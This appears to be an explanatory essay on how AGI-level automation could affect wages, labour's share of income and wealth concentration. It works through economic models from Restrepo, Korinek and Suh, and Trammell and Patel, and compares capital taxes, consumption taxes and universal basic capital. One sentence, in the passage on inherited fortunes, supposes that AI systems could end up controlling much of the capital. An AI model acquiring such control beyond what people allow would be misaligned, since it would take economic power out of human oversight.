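An AI that could match top researchers could probably do most other people's work too. In some economic models wages then rise forever, in others they collapse, and in several they hold up while labour's share of income falls towards zero. These predictions depend on assumptions, especially about how easily AI can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution

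The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Adding machines raises their owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, the workers' share rises instead, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them.

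A standard formula is

output = (0.5 × K^e + 0.5 × L^e)^(1/e)

where K is AI capital (chips, data centres and robots), L is labour and e is 1 − 1/elasticity. With one unit of each, output is 1 and labour and capital each get half. Now let capital per worker rise a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 2, e is 0.5 and the bracket comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so output is 5.5², or about 30. Labour contributes 0.5 of the 5.5, so it gets 9% of output, or 2.75. Its share has fallen from 50% to 9%, but the wage has risen 5.5 times.

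The table shows the same hundredfold rise for other elasticities. Except for labour's share, the figures are multiples of the starting value.

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 99% | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 5.5 | 9% | 0.55 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 1 | 1% | 1 |

Workers can therefore get much richer while their share of income collapses. Only in the last row do they gain nothing.

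### When AI can do the same job

As in the three-group model, no employer will pay people more than it costs to have AI do the same work equally well. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that wages can stay high under this cap if a robot that matches a person requires a lot of capital. If the robot cost $1 million and investors wanted a 10% return, using it would cost at least $100,000 a year, and a worker could earn that much too.

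*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this argument to the whole economy. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers can do all valuable work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck that must expand for the economy to keep growing. In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. After that, a worker is worth only the compute that their work saves.

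Suppose a unit of compute produces $3 of output an hour and it takes ten units to replace a worker, so the worker earns $30 an hour. With 90 units of compute per worker, output is $300 an hour and labour gets 10% of it. With 990 units, output is $3,000, the wage is still $30 and labour gets 1%.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. If replacing a person takes 10^16, replacing eight billion people takes 8 × 10^25, which is 80,000 times the world's total. The model's upper limit on labour's share would fall to half only after compute had grown that much, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. An AI may need far more or less compute than a brain does, so the date could be very different.

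People might keep doing some work that may not be a bottleneck, such as hospitality or live performance, but its pay could not rise above the cost of automating it. The hosts of a podcast on Empiricrafting expect such work to keep labour's share of income above zero for centuries.

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, produce the old way and earn their old wages. This argument holds only if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the group also needed land or energy, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

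Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", because Restrepo compares AGI with a world without any automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated and workers could lose from automating the rest. They also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast, because yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. One of their examples, the best AI's 2025 score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, is out of date. By November 2026 a model had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

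How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm spreads as soon as it works, people whose work AI can't do yet earn a growing premium, then lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

### If some tasks stay out of reach

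*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so output depends on all of them getting done.

An example with invented numbers shows how wages can rise and then collapse. There is one unit of labour, machines do a task as well as people once they can do it at all, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. If machines do a fraction m of the tasks, then

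output = 1 / (m²/K + (1−m)²)

wage = (1−m)² × output²

With three units of capital and half the tasks automated, output is 1 / (0.25/3 + 0.25) = 3 and the wage is 0.25 × 3² = 2.25.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
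| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first automation helps workers, because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But with three units of capital, once machines can do more than 75% of tasks, there is not enough human-only work for everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines and earn what a machine earns. This sets everyone's wage, which stays at 1 from then on. With nine units of capital, this happens at 90%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

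If capital were unlimited, the wage would be 1/(1−m)², where m is the share of tasks automated. It would be 4 with half the tasks automated and 10,000 with 99% automated, but with all tasks automated it would drop back to 1, its level with no automation. So automating the last few tasks would affect wages more than automating all the others.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise for ever, at about the pace of the past century.
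- If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth is much faster but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If that takes five years, growth is faster still, and wages collapse sooner.
- If there is a burst of automation and then a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and later recover as capital catches up.

They also find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even if machines could do them. When workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most people's work loses its value. Compute may earn very high returns for a long time but eventually earns no more than other capital.

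Other economists expect the hard tasks to limit AI's effects for much longer. Charles Jones compares an economic explosion with a future in which bottlenecks hold growth back, according to the review of the field in Ruan (2026), *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. In the example above, if people still had to do half the tasks, even unlimited capital could at most quadruple output, and nearly all the income would go to labour.

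Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains in the near term. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves there. If AI took over 5% of the economy's work and cut its cost by 15%, output would rise by about 0.75%. His own upper estimate for ten years was below 1%. But he took his cost savings from early studies of chatbots, and agents that complete whole tasks could raise both the share of work affected and the savings.

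### When average wages must rise

*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology raises average wages if the prices of investment goods, such as machines, fall relative to those of consumer goods, as they have in the past. The Bank of England's slides *The Labour Market Impact* list the other main assumptions: perfect competition, a constant interest rate, a fixed supply of labour, and output that doubles when all inputs double.

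The result depends on the interest rate. Suppose investors will put any amount of money into machines for a 5% return. If a new machine earns 20%, they build more until competition pushes the return back to 5%. Capital owners can't keep the extra gain, so it goes to workers. Workers gain on average, but some groups can still lose.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation, wages can fall before full automation while capital owners earn high returns for a time. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. The AI industry doesn't currently meet Caselli and Manning's condition of perfect competition, under which Nvidia couldn't keep $67 of every $100 of sales as operating profit, as it does now. If profits this high last, workers could lose on average even though machines are getting cheaper.

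### Would wealth concentrate without limit?

None of these models covers who would own the capital. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, after full automation, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time, or their heirs. They call a steep, worldwide tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent this. They predict extreme inequality rather than poverty, and accept that wages could be very high.

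Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital did not easily replace labour in the United States. Extra capital therefore earned so much less that its owners' share of income fell, as in the top row of the elasticity table. The argument that AI will change this rests on several premises.

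In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is not enough to drive labour's share of income to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, capital must also keep growing forever, so new machines must always earn more than it costs to keep them. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital must earn at least 33% a year.

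In the elasticity-of-2 example, if capital earns 50% a year at the start, its return falls towards 25% as it accumulates, but never below that. If capital has to earn 33%, accumulation stops at about ten units per worker and labour's share settles at 24%. With the same technology, if hardware lost only 10% of its value a year, capital would have to earn 13%, so accumulation would never stop and labour's share would go to zero. Fast progress makes hardware obsolete sooner, which raises the return capital has to earn.

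**Capital is much less equally owned than labour.** In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, income inequality would be at least as high as wealth inequality is now. Trammell and Patel expect it would be higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

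**The richest will keep pulling ahead.** If one family's $1 billion grows at 10% a year and another's $1 million grows at 8%, the first family goes from 1,000 times as rich as the second to 2,500 times as rich in 50 years. One reason to expect higher returns for the richest is that large investors can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic's valuation, for example, had risen about 24-fold in the 20 months before the public could buy shares. But Amazon and Google owned large stakes, so their shareholders benefited too. Trammell and Patel also acknowledge that AI could make it easier for small investors to pool their money.

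Fortunes tend to fade because heirs spend them and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to last, because new ones will become rarer when AI systems are the entrepreneurs and trusts will stop heirs from spending old ones. This assumes that property rights survive. Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* adds that it also assumes the world will go on supporting people at all. AI systems could also end up controlling much of the capital.

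Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers for as long as their work still matters. In the earlier example, capital has to earn 33%, which covers 30% depreciation and a 3% return to savers. If the government takes half of capital's income after depreciation, capital must earn 6% after depreciation to leave savers with the same 3%, so the required rate rises to 36%. Capital per worker then falls from 9.8 units to 5.2, and the wage falls by 21%. The tax raises 0.15 units per worker, but each worker loses 0.21, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

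That result depends on savers refusing a lower return. If the rich keep investing anyway, more of the tax falls on them. Once machines can do everything, the wage no longer depends on how much capital there is, so the tax would slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede, but would not lower wages.

They also expect capital to escape national taxes more easily. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into whichever of two countries has lower taxes needs about a decade to have twice as much there. If capital earns 100% a year, the investor needs at most a year.

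### Labour's share so far

Labour's share of American nonfarm business output fell from above 60% around 2000 to a record low of 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of the whole American economy has risen less than its share of nonfarm business. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share worldwide had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, with over a third of the drop between 2019 and 2022.

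AI may already have contributed to a fall in labour's share of income. Over the year to the third quarter, American output per hour rose 1.1 percentage points faster than real hourly pay. If consumer prices and business prices rose equally, that would lower labour's share by about 0.6 percentage points. Nvidia's annualised profit doubled over roughly the same period, rising by about $155 billion. If all of that increase counts as American output, it would by itself lower labour's share by about 0.3 points, but because of high chip prices rather than AI replacing workers.

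AI's effect on labour's share of income is hard to separate from other influences. The growth of superstar firms was already lowering labour's share before generative AI. The official measure also counts depreciation in the non-labour share, so spending more on chips that soon wear out can lower labour's share without making anyone richer. A 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues found that AI development lowered labour's share in European regions, but a regional result doesn't show how much of a national fall is due to AI.

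### Taxes and public ownership as tests of the models

A tax or a public fund can work well in one of these models and fail in another. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals in three cases: AI remains a tool, automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them. In the last case, they expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income falls to zero, while chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners get almost all income.

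| Proposal | Helps most if | Fails or does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use, such as a charge per token | AI companies earn large profits | Profits move to the owners of chips and robots |
| Tax on capital, paid out equally | Labour's share falls close to zero | People still depend on wages and savers cut back |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Labour's share is falling but people still buy most of what the economy makes | AI systems use much of the output themselves |
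| Equal shares in capital for everyone | Capital income grows fast | People can sell their shares |

A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. With a 20% tax, $100 buys $83 of goods today. If the $100 is saved for a year at 5% interest, it buys $87.50 of goods, which is 5% more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying on such taxes while labour's share is falling. They compare taxing AI systems that run on their own to harvesting a growing resource, where the right rate depends on how much people value the future. An AI sector worth $1 trillion that grew 20% a year would be worth $38 trillion after 20 years, but about $14 trillion if the government took 5% of it every year.

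Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, in which everyone owns a share of the economy's capital that they can't sell. This works as insurance when we don't know which model is right. Suppose a public fund owns a tenth of all capital and pays everyone an equal dividend. If output per person is $100,000 and capital gets 40% of it, the dividend is $4,000. If AI raises output per person to $300,000 and capital's share to 90%, the dividend is $27,000. But if capital's share rises to 90% without any growth, the dividend is only $9,000, which would not make up for the $50,000 per person lost in wages.

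Their framework doesn't answer Albrecht's objection, because it assumes that households keep saving enough for the economy to grow. A government that took a tenth of all shares without paying for them might discourage investment as much as a tax would. Buying the shares would avoid this, but the government would first have to raise the money.

*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) concludes from a model of automation that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", because nobody knows yet whether AI will mainly replace workers or make them more productive. A tax could instead depend on measured outcomes, for example by rising automatically when labour's share of income falls. It would need a measure that can tell a lasting fall from one caused by a temporary surge in chip profits.
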